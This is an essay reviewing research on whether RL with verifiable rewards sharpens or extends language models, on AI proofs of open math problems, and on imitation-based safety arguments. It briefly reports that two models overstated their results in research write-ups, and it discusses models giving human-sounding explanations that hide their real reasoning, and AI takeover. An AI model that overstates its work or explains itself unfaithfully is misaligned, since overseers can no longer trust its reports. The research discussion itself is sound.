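If RLVR only sharpened the base model, we could skip the training and sample from a sharpened version instead. Karan and Du (2025) proposed doing this with power sampling, which aims to draw whole answers in proportion to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 4$, this is the distribution that squaring twice produced on questions A and B.

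Power sampling uses a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. The program writes part of an answer, repeatedly proposes to rewrite some of it, and tends to keep the versions to which the base model assigns higher probability. This requires no verifier or training. Lowering the temperature one token at a time doesn't give the same distribution, because it ignores how good the possible continuations are.

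Karan and Du reported results close to those of GRPO on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on harder problems, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Power sampling | After RLVR |
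|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 22.9 |

Power sampling helped slightly on MATH-500 and did no better than greedy decoding on AIME. It also didn't extend the model's reach, solving 400 of the MATH-500 problems with eight attempts each, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling. This supports the view that sharpening alone doesn't fully explain what RLVR does, at least on hard problems. However, the sampler handled long answers poorly. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, so some of the shortfall may come from the sampler failing to reach the sharpened distribution.

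To test how many of the trained model's choices the base model needed, Zhang and colleagues then ran both models side by side on 120 AIME problems. Where the two disagreed about the most likely next token, they used the trained model's choice. Everywhere else, they sampled from the base model. Taking only about 4% of the tokens from the trained model raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RLVR. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain.

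The fact that the base model still wrote 96% of the text is weak support for the ceiling side, because each borrowed token changes everything that follows. The responses also became almost twice as long. The choice of token mattered too, since accuracy was only 14.7% when the base model had the same opening word but used its own most likely token at the points of disagreement. At a few important points, the base model's most likely continuation was often wrong, much as on question B, and sharpening would only have made it more likely.

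Borrowing also preserved more variety than training did. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% and the trained model solved 61.4%. So the knowledge RLVR added doesn't have to come with the loss of reach that ordinary training causes.

### Questions that came within reach

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for a skill that a language model couldn't have picked up from the web. They invented a programming language for *Manufactoria*, a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the model must write a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After RLVR on 742 other puzzles from the same family, it solved all 100.

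The usual reward, 1 for a perfect program and 0 for anything else, failed to achieve this because no attempt succeeded. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. This partial credit soon stopped helping and left the rate of perfect programs below 1%, but those few successes were enough for a second stage with the all-or-nothing reward. The rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more training steps, then climbed rapidly to nearly 100%.

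The 128 attempts at each puzzle rule out only success rates above 2.3% for that puzzle. But the 100 puzzles together had 12,800 attempts, so the average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,300. The model's rise from that rate to near-certain success on new puzzles is good evidence that training can bring a whole family of problems within practical reach, but not that it always can. On a harder family, partial credit improved a little, but the model never wrote a perfect program.

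*Maximum likelihood* training is a more general attempt to make better use of rare successes. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average success rate $p$ over the training questions. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising the average of $\log p$, which for each question equals

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Since $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail, this objective rewards success within any number of attempts, not just on the first. It weights each question by $1/p$ relative to ordinary reinforcement learning, so a question with a 1% success rate gets a weight of 100, compared with about 10 under GRPO. Training only approximates these weights because the number of attempts per question is limited. Implementing the objective takes a simple change, which is to divide by the number of successful attempts instead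 of the total number.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the new objective, MaxRL, and separately with GRPO. They then sampled the base model and both trained models 4,096 times on each of the 30 problems from AIME 2025. The base model and the GRPO model each solved 23. The MaxRL model solved 27, including every problem that either of the others solved and three that neither did.

Those three problems are weak evidence of new ability. MaxRL produced 15 correct answers to them in 12,288 attempts, and guessing uniformly among whole numbers from 0 to 999 would produce about 12. The models don't guess uniformly, and the researchers found that the base model assigned the successful responses very low probability, but they checked only the final answers. It is more persuasive that MaxRL improved on the base model at large $k$ in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The shrinking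 reach that Yue and colleagues observed therefore seems to be partly a property of GRPO-like objectives rather than an unavoidable result of RLVR.

The third positive result concerns agents that search through documents. In *KARL*, Databricks AI Research (2026) trained an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, to issue search queries and write answers from what it found. On biomedical questions that require a report, the best of two answers from the model after three rounds of training scored higher than the best of 16 from the starting model.

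In a different set of questions, the starting model failed some in all 16 attempts. These were excluded from training, but the trained model solved 37.2% of them at least once in 16 attempts. None of the questions that the starting model had always got right became unsolvable.

Sixteen attempts are very few for a claim about reach. If a model solves a question 3% of the time, it has about a 61% chance of failing all 16 attempts and, without any training, about a 39% chance of solving it in another 16. *KARL* doesn't include a second sample from the starting model as a control, which would show how many of these questions the model missed by chance the first time. The comparison of two attempts with 16 shows a real improvement, but *KARL* doesn't show what would happen at 1,000 attempts, where the curves for starting and trained models have crossed in other experiments.

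### How a lesson reaches other questions

The formula for the best solution under a KL penalty only reweights the base model's answers, which can make the sharpening account seem inevitable. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use it to work out when a rare answer $a$ overtakes a common answer $b$. If $R$ is the reward, the trained model's odds satisfy

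$$\log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

Suppose a correct answer $a$ starts out a million times less likely than a wrong answer $b$. It overtakes $b$ once $\beta$ falls below about 0.07. So reweighting can make an extremely rare answer the most likely one, provided the model gives it at least once during training.

The formula also leaves out the effect of shared weights. Nguyen and colleagues give an approximation for how one small training update on answer $y$ to question $x$ affects answer $y'$ to question $x'$:

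$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, A(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x')$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is the credit that $y$ received. The last part is the dot product of two gradients, each giving a direction to move the weights that makes its answer more likely. Rewarding one answer raises the probability of the other answer if the two directions are similar, even if the model has never given that other answer, and lowers it if they are opposed.

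Nguyen and colleagues found that as RLVR continued, learning to solve some problems increasingly reduced the probability of correct solutions to others. After about 300 steps, the trained model solved fewer problems than the base model when each had 256 attempts per problem. Most of the reward came from problems that the model already solved frequently, so those problems dominated the updates. Results at large $k$ improved when training concentrated on problems with a low success rate and used a different penalty for departing from the base model. Interference between problems probably contributed to the losses that Wu and colleagues counted.

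Training on some problems can also help a model solve others. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, using only basic versions of six problem types. It then solved 50–75% of slightly harder versions and 60–70% of problems that combined two types, such as a moving box with gravity. Before training, it had solved almost none of the combined problems. It still failed when the solution required a different idea, such as recognising that a special starting position makes the motion repeat exactly.

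Transfer seems to depend more on whether the problems share a method than on whether their difficulty increases gradually. In the *Manufactoria* experiments, practice on pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model for puzzles it had previously failed, but practice on equally difficult number-comparison puzzles did not.

Arithmetic is a natural test of this kind of transfer because adding longer numbers means repeating the same steps more times. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers*, reported that models could learn from their own solutions to do arithmetic on numbers longer than any in their original training. Reweighting the original model's answers to each question separately can't explain why practice on one length helps with the next, so the improvement must come through the weights that the model uses for both lengths.

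### Thirty-five successful groups

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) uses a small artificial world to measure how many successes a model needs to see before a lesson spreads. An agent in a room has to get past an obstacle, such as a locked chest, and has two tools, such as a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a few games, the lock has changed, so only the hammer works. Every failure looks the same.

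Suppose the lock has changed in 5% of games. After the key has failed $k$ times, the probability that the lock has changed is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

$\pi(k)$ is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. If the agent has one try left, the hammer works with probability $\pi(k)$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-\pi(k))$, so switching to the hammer is better once $\pi(k)$ exceeds about 44%. The best strategy is to try the key twice and then use the hammer.

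The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million written-out games and controlled how often those games showed a player switching in time. The rate of switching after two failures ranged from once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000. They then trained each model with GRPO for 102,400 attempts, rewarding it only for leaving the room. A group of attempts at one problem can teach the model to switch only if at least one attempt switches and earns the reward.

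The results match what the sharpening account predicts. When switching occurred once in 23 decisions, 21 of 30 runs learned it. When it occurred once in 232 decisions or less often, none of 90 runs did. In those 90 runs, training reduced the small probability of switching by a quarter to a half because it kept rewarding the key.

In between, the runs were nearly all-or-nothing. There were nine rules, each with its own obstacle and usual tool. Out of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools on none of the rules, 53 learned to switch on all nine, and 19 learned to switch on some. In one successful run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from its successes with other obstacles to try the other tool after the usual one fails.

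Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict which runs would learn the switch before training began. Let $q_i$ be the base model's chance, in one attempt at problem $i$, of switching at the right time and winning. If each group has $N$ attempts and the run presents each problem $r$ times, the expected number of successful groups is

$$D = \sum_i r\left(1-(1-q_i)^N\right)$$

The formula counts a group only once, no matter how many of its attempts succeed. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch was 10% with about 10 expected successful groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80.

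This count explains results that the number of attempts alone can't. Nine of 10 runs learned the switch with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256 and the same total number of attempts. With the larger groups, those attempts covered only 400 problems. The lock had changed in about 20 of them, so at most about 20 groups could succeed. When the same 400 problems were presented eight times each, all 10 runs learned the switch.

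The count also predicted the effect of a larger training budget. When switching occurred once in 232 decisions, no run learned it on the original budget. The researchers then gave ten new runs four times as much training and another ten eight times as much. The formula predicted that 15.1 of these 20 runs would learn to switch, and 15 did. If switching were ten times rarer, the formula predicts that a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of learning it.

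Spending the budget on one long run worked better than dividing it among eight fresh starts. Nine of 10 long runs succeeded, while only 3 of 10 sets of eight shorter runs included a success. Restarting discards early progress that is too small to see in the score but still makes later successes more likely.

The exact figure of 35 probably won't apply elsewhere. The researchers repeated some of their tests in 910 runs with different settings and models of 1.3 million to 85 million parameters. The number of successful groups always predicted the results better than the number of attempts or problems did, but the threshold changed. A lower learning rate doubled or tripled the threshold, and a strong KL penalty raised it by about half. The tests also used a vocabulary of 108 tokens and rules that all had the same structure, which makes it unusually easy for learning to generalize.

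### From a yes-or-no question to a budget

Li and Liu say that training *elicits* a capability if the model could already produce the behaviour within some budget of sampling and search, and *creates* one if it makes behaviour outside that budget reachable. The same training run can therefore count as creation with a budget of 16 attempts and as elicitation with a budget of 10,000. Li and Liu don't offer a single way to measure reach, but under their definition, a claim about reach is incomplete without a budget.

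Much of the disagreement between the experiments then disappears. Du and colleagues studied problems that the original model solved about a quarter of the time, so it's no surprise that 64 attempts were enough. *KARL* reports improvement beyond 16 attempts but gives no results for thousands of attempts. Wu and colleagues allowed thousands and found that models usually lose more solvable questions than they gain from existing training methods. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues show how the same method can sharpen a model at one training budget and teach it a new skill at a larger one.

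The number of attempts in training matters, as does the number in the test. Suppose a useful method succeeds in 1 attempt in 10,000, and successes are rare enough that each falls in a different group. Getting 35 successful groups then takes about 350,000 attempts. Sun and colleagues made 768 attempts per training step, or about 346,000 over the 450 steps before their model's sudden improvement. At a success rate of one in a billion, getting 35 successful groups would take 35 billion attempts, which would put the method out of reach for most practical purposes.

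Partial credit and easier practice problems raise the success rate before the main training begins, so a low initial success rate doesn't by itself show that a skill is out of reach. The rate would have to be low at every stage developers could use to approach the skill, which is much harder to establish.

An experiment on a large model could settle the matter better than another comparison of pass@k curves. It would need problems that share an unfamiliar method and a verifier that checks the entire solution, such as programs in an invented language or formal proofs. Numerical answers would leave too much room for guessing. The experiment could then go as follows:

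1. Estimate the base model's success rate on each training problem before training. Where successes are too rare to sample directly, estimate the chance of each step and combine them, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did for decisions in their game.
2. Use those rates to predict, in advance, how many successful groups each of several training budgets should produce.
3. Train several copies at every budget, since a single run near the threshold can succeed or fail by chance. Train other copies with a self-reward and with random rewards, to separate what the verifier adds from sharpening and from practice.
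4. Test all the copies on new problems that use the same method. Give the base model a fresh set of attempts too, with a total budget at least as large as the training and test budgets combined.

If the trained model solves the new problems in a few attempts and the base model fails even with the whole combined budget, training has extended the model's practical reach. If the base model solves them too, training has greatly reduced the sampling needed without extending that reach. If larger training budgets never help on problems where the count predicts success, the count doesn't carry over to large models, and the case for a limit near the base model's reach becomes considerably stronger.

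Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made a first attempt with OLMo-3-7B. On single decisions, the model's final version was more likely to abandon a tool after one failure when the tool's link to the obstacle was weak. But it won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly because it replied with invalid actions, so they couldn't test the count on it.

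## What AI results beyond the human record show

Pass@k experiments compare a trained model with its base model, not with people. Open problems in mathematics allow a direct comparison with people, because an open problem is one that nobody has solved. AI systems solved hundreds of them in late 2026.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of these problems and solve special cases of another 27%. In November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on random inputs. Two weeks later, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*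 (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code. In December, Anthropic's Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

### Which ceilings are gone

AI has solved mathematical problems that the leading experts on them hadn't, so its ability in mathematics is no longer capped at what people have already produced or at the level of the best individual. OpenAI's results also span most broad areas of mathematics, far more than any one mathematician works in.

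Many of the open problems that AI has solved had defeated serious efforts. The October release solved problems about percolation, the study of how connected clusters form at random. Häggström (2026) recalls in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* that he worked on these problems without success in the 1990s and early 2000s. Scott Aaronson, who posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with Andris Ambainis, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that some researchers had organised their whole research programmes around it. An open problem can still be easy if nobody has really tried it, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a benchmark of unsolved problems, cautions that mathematical results aren't all equally significant.

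The results don't refute a ceiling at what people could eventually produce. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years. A ceiling at what people could produce in a given time is easier to test. People had about 17 years and didn't find a proof. PSI's system found one on the third day of a run, though it had those 17 years of human work to build on.

A machine can also exceed the human record just by doing more work. The physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to carry out a calculation in a simplified theory of particle physics. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) explains that he wanted a problem that physicists knew how to solve in principle but that seemed to need too much computation. Claude succeeded within about a month. The result went beyond what physicists had produced but didn't require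 an idea they lacked. The mathematical results are more informative about ceilings because nobody knew how to prove them.

### How much help the models had

OpenAI's model needed little guidance once people had chosen and stated the problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts average compute use at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive way of running its public models. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000.

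These figures cover only the attempts that produced results. The model tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372, or 9%. If it used as much computation on each failure as on each success, each result took an average of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro, including the failures. For problems of this kind, that is still a modest amount of searching. But one of the most important results is an exception. The model proved that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are spaced, never have a real part above 7/8. OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took much more computation.

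PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes a research system that ran instances of a non-public Anthropic model. After finding a complete proof, the system went on to related problems and improved the original result twice while working on them. Aaronson doesn't know how much the system contributed compared with the model inside it.

The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. An internal Claude model constructed an operator that doesn't. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic's researchers read the proof, confirmed it and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean version of the proof,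 and it passed three separate checking programs.

Lean seems to have played a larger part in confirming these proofs than in finding them. For an earlier set of results, released by OpenAI in August, the model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then translated the arguments into Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. Of the October results, 42% had a complete Lean proof by 10 October. OpenAI was willing to publish the model's arguments for the others without one.

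The model therefore probably did not find most of its proofs by submitting guesses to Lean until one passed. It might have used Lean on parts of an argument, and developers might have used Lean heavily during training. But something other than a complete formal check must have separated the publishable arguments from the failures. If the model did this by its own judgement, it was much better at recognising a sound proof than the small models whose grades of their own work added almost nothing.

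Searching for examples doesn't explain most of the results either. A counterexample can be easy to check once someone proposes it, so a program can sometimes find one by trying many candidates. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, and even a counterexample may need a difficult proof. The proof that Claude's operator works, for example, has to rule out infinitely many possible subspaces.

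### Known tools and new ideas

Mathematicians have described some of the arguments as extensions of existing work and at least one as alien.

The Aaronson-Ambainis proof builds on existing work. The conjecture concerns a polynomial $p$ of degree $d$ in many variables. Each variable is 0 or 1, and the value of the polynomial always lies between 0 and 1. A variable's influence measures how much $p$ changes, on average, when that variable flips. The theorem is that some variable $i$ satisfies

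$$\text{Inf}_i(p) \geq \left(\frac{\text{Var}(p)}{d}\right)^{c}$$

up to a constant factor, where $\text{Var}(p)$ measures how much the polynomial varies and $c$ is a fixed number. The bound doesn't depend on the number of variables. An ordinary computer can therefore predict what a quantum algorithm will do on most inputs by repeatedly reading the most influential bit. Eventually no influential bit remains, so the polynomial must be nearly constant.

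*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) divides the proof into four steps and relates each to existing work, which comes from the analysis of Boolean functions and probabilistic combinatorics. Blanc and colleagues had themselves proved a special case in August. They told PSI that the proof extends several lines of research and brings everything together "in a rather magical way". Combining research in this way resembles answering the questions that no single expert could answer in the transcendence experiments, though on a far larger scale.

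The result about the zeta function also relies on combining methods. Leech and colleagues note that the 199-page paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. They also quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined a proof of this result that didn't also prove the full Riemann hypothesis. Combining known methods can evidently still produce a kind of proof that experts hadn't imagined.

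The model also produced a proof for Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had answered the version for whole numbers in 1970. They hoped to transfer the answer by defining the whole numbers inside the fractions with a certain kind of formula, but nobody could find one. The model's proof doesn't use such a formula, but it does depend on two other new results from the same release. The model was therefore already building on its own discoveries, much as Schaul imagined for a program that adds its proofs to a growing library.

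The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to be the least familiar. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for many years towards a proof, thought that the model had invented a completely new code, built recursively and unlike the two codes researchers normally use (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). She also thought a more natural proof might still exist. These were her first impressions on the evening of the release, when hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs.

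The source of the ideas matters less for the ceiling than it might seem, because human mathematicians also work mostly by combining and extending what others have done. If combining and extending existing work is enough to solve problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, human text contains the material for results well beyond the human record. This does not explain how the model learned to make the combinations.

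### When experts expected a different answer

In at least two cases, the proved answer was one that many experts had thought wrong. Multiplying two $n \times n$ tables of numbers takes roughly $n^{\omega}$ steps, where $\omega$ is the exponent of matrix multiplication. The method students learn has an exponent of 3, so doubling $n$ multiplies the work by 8. Volker Strassen found a method in the late 1960s with an exponent of about 2.81. The exponent can't be below 2, because the answer has $n^2$ entries.

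Aaronson often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that $\omega$ was exactly 2, though he was sceptical. In November, OpenAI's model proved that it is 9/4, as *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes. Doubling $n$ therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, even with the best possible method. The October release also settled the unitary synthesis problem, which Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007. It asks whether a quantum computer can efficiently perform any operation if it can consult a suitable source of yes-or-no answers. The answer is yes, though most experts had expected the opposite.

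These problems look like question B, where most people share a wrong belief. If the model had learned only what experts tend to say about $\omega$, and training had sharpened that, it would have answered 2, so sharpened expert opinion about the final answer can't explain the result.

Sharpening could still explain part of how the model reached its answer, if most steps of the proof resemble question A. A model that had learned to take such steps reliably could follow them to an answer that its sources rejected. But a person or a system also has to choose which steps to take, and expert opinion is a poor guide when it favors the wrong conclusion. Training with a verifier would probably help most with that choice, although the proof doesn't show whether it did.

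### What success on one prompt shows

Suppose OpenAI's model attempted each of the 4,000 problems once. Problems on which it had less than a 1% chance of success would have contributed, on average, no more than 40 of the 372 results. Its chance was therefore probably at least 1% on roughly nine in ten of the problems where it made progress, so the trained model finds these answers fairly readily.

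However, one prompt isn't equivalent to one attempt in the pass@k experiments. Some of those experiments limited answers to 8,192 tokens. A single run, at 1 to 20 million tokens, contains as much text as about 120 to 2,400 answers of that length. An agent could try and abandon many approaches during the run before writing up one that worked.

Success on one prompt shows even less about the base model. Training with a verifier and the usual KL penalty ideally multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a factor that depends on the penalty's weight. Suppose the trained model succeeds half the time. If training multiplied the odds by 10, the base model would have succeeded about 9% of the time and could have found the proof in a few dozen attempts. With a factor of a trillion, it would have needed about a trillion attempts. Real training also transfers lessons between problems, so the base model's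 chance could be lower still.

To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to run the base model on the same problems with a comparable budget. This would help settle whether training extended the model's practical reach, but the human record is no longer a ceiling whatever the result. If the base model could find the proofs in a feasible number of attempts, learning to predict mostly human text was already enough to reach results beyond the human record. If it couldn't, later training or search made the proofs feasible to find.

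In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, objects that OpenAI disclosed too little for outsiders to know the model's architecture, its training or the procedure that produced the proofs. He thinks the system could be a step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data that doesn't extend beyond fields where answers can be verified.

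The second possibility would be a striking result for the argument about ceilings, though Marcus offers it as a reason not to be too impressed. It would mean that a model trained on human text had surpassed the human record because a verifier supplied what people couldn't. AlphaGo Zero had already surpassed human play in Go, but it didn't learn from people, and Go has simple rules. Marcus is right that such a success might not carry over to other fields. AI research is a useful place to check because results there take much longer to verify.

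### Where verdicts are slow

To find out whether a new way of training AI models works, researchers have to train models with it and compare the results. This can take hours or weeks, costs money, and gives noisy answers. A result on a small model may not hold for a large one.

Epoch AI tested this kind of invention in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to find a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and neither model had seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Lean would reject an overstated proof, but no comparable check stops human or AI researchers from reading too much into a noisy experiment. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores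 aren't good evidence about invention.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) seems to point the other way. Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent, the same throughout, ran the experiments. For each task, they compared the model with the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, making the same progress with a little under half as much. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

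The comparison is strict in one respect, because a different expert could set the standard on each task, whereas transcendence requires a model to beat only the expert with the best average. But the standard came from only 24 recruits working on set tasks. Epoch AI's models had to match a method that came out of a large and competitive field, which is much closer to the human record. A model could be better than any of the 24 at choosing the next experiment and still be unable to invent that method.

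### Does the pattern point to verifiers?

If verifiers lift the ceiling, models should be furthest ahead of people where checks are quick and reliable. Mathematics and Epoch AI's study both fit this prediction very well. *TasteVal* fits less well, because the model beat experts in a field with slow checks. Training on many small research tasks that a computer could score might explain this result, since a model can still learn something from a slow verifier. But if every measurable outcome counts as a verifier, the account would be hard to refute.

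Other explanations predict much the same pattern. In mathematics, the answer follows from the axioms, so a model can in principle reach it by thinking. How a neural network responds to a new training method depends partly on facts that nobody can find without experiments. A model might therefore do better at mathematics than at AI research even if it had never trained with a verifier. Human text may also contain more of what a model needs for mathematics, because mathematicians publish their arguments in full while AI companies keep many of their methods secret.

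The models that failed Epoch AI's test also differ from the unreleased ones that proved the theorems, so some of the gap may come from differences between generations of models rather than between fields.

The number of attempts also makes the contrast less clear. OpenAI's model reported no progress on about 91% of the problems it tried. If each of Epoch AI's two models had the same 9% chance of success, and their results were independent, both would fail about 82% of the time. Two failures on one task would therefore be likely even if AI were as good at inventing training methods as at solving open problems. But people had already invented the training method and hadn't solved the mathematical problems, so the failures may be more significant than this calculation suggests.

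The October results could provide a better test. Lean's library of existing mathematics covers some areas thoroughly and others hardly at all, and training with Lean is easier in the well-covered areas. If that training explains the model's successes, its success rate should be higher in those areas, even after allowing for the problems' difficulty and how much people have written about them. If the success rate depends only on the amount of human writing, pooled knowledge becomes the better explanation. The test would need the subject of all 4,000 problems, including the 3,600 or so on which the model failed. It also wouldn't measure the effect of training with other kinds of verifier, such as numerical answers, so a negative result would count against Lean more than against verifiers in general.

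## Safety arguments that rest on imitating people

The models that solved open problems in 2026 probably had a great deal of training besides imitation, so their results don't show what would happen if developers deliberately kept a system close to human behaviour. Proposals for such imitation-bounded designs often treat three arguments as one. The capability argument is that the system can't do more than people can. The behaviour argument is that it won't do what people wouldn't do, and the legibility argument is that it reasons in ways people can follow.

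Any of these can hold without the others. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but it is harmless. A fraudster has only human abilities but uses them to cheat people. An experienced doctor may be skilled and well-meaning but unable to explain how they recognised a rare disease.

### Staying within human ability

Conjecture, a London AI company, relied on the capability argument in a 2023 proposal called cognitive emulation. The company thinks making AI as general and powerful as possible is inherently dangerous. It wants to build systems whose abilities stay within a range people already know how to manage.

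Laws, audits and workplace rules rest on the assumption that nobody is far more capable than everyone else. A system that stays within the human range should fit into them, while a much more capable one might get around them all. Developers would also have less reason to fear that a system limited to the human range had become dangerous without anyone noticing. Conjecture points out that people discovered many of GPT-3's abilities only long after its release.

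The argument doesn't assume that people are good. Conjecture says that human thinking may not be unusually robust, but that people have long experience of the conditions in which it works tolerably well. One reader of the proposal disputed even the claim about experience, because people can't reliably stop corporations, including those racing to build AI, from behaving badly. The objection is fair, but because a corporation is many people working together, it mainly shows that a ceiling at the level of an organisation would be much less reassuring than one at the level of an individual.

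The ceiling is supposed to come from the way developers build the system, and Conjecture doesn't claim that training on human text produces it. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), published a few months after the proposal, rules out the common methods of relying on the most intelligent model available, deploying autonomous agents, and using optimisation to train a single network to make all the decisions. Developers would instead build a library of modules, each for a specific human-level task, and keep a person involved in running them. Conjecture also thinks that large language models work quite differently from human thought. Evidence that such models can surpass people therefore supports the decision to use them sparingly.

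Human-level parts can make up a system well beyond human level. A library with one competent module for each of several hundred occupations would have a wider range of ability than any person, and a long chain of modules that rarely made mistakes could complete tasks that people nearly always fail. Limiting each module is therefore not enough unless there is also a limit on what users can assemble from them. Conjecture wants users to be able to keep the whole system within the human range, but it withheld most of the technical details from the 2023 proposal, so it is hard to judge whether this would work.

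Conjecture accepts that even if its approach succeeded completely, a malicious or careless user could still do serious harm with such a system. It describes the aim as moving from a problem of misalignment to one of misuse.

### Reasoning that people can follow

The other half of cognitive emulation is legibility. Conjecture wants systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The system can use any kind of software, and doesn't have to simulate a brain, as long as its steps correspond to steps in human reasoning and nothing hidden affects the result. Conjecture calls computation that works without anyone knowing why "Magic". It accepts that some Magic is unavoidable, and counts much of human intuition as Magic too, but wants developers to use as little as they can and keep track of where it is.

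If people can read each step a system takes, they can find the one that went wrong and change it. They don't have to judge the system only by its answers, which is difficult when they can't answer the question themselves.

Conjecture's founders developed this idea further under the name "cognitive software". Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, observe that in most engineering, people can't build much beyond what they understand. A program that nobody understands eventually becomes too fragile to extend. Neural networks lack this limit, because developers can make them more capable by adding data and computing power without understanding them any better. Leahy and Alfour want AI to be more like written instructions for an intern, which other people can read, test and correct.

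Imitation training doesn't by itself make a model's reasoning legible, because it rewards the model for matching what people write, however it arrives at the match. The model's process can be very different from the writer's, as in Yudkowsky's example, where the writer multiplied two primes and listed the product before them, so a model predicting the primes has to factor the product. A model could also learn to write explanations that sound human but don't describe how it reached its answer.

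Legibility doesn't require a human-level ceiling either. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture went beyond what people had managed, yet experts could divide it into four steps and relate each one to existing work. The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis is a harder case. Each of its 17.4 million lines of Lean follows explicit rules, but reading them all at one line per second, without a break, would take about 200 days. People might be able to follow every step of a system's reasoning and still not know what it is doing overall.

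### Doing only what people would do

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter give the clearest statement of the behaviour argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025). They argue that a very advanced system trained only to predict what a person would do, and then to do it, would probably not take control of humanity and cause or allow human extinction.

No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had it. A system that took such control and accepted extinction would therefore be an obviously bad imitation of a person. An advanced imitator should not make that error, and more powerful training should bring it closer to human behavior, which is safe in this respect.

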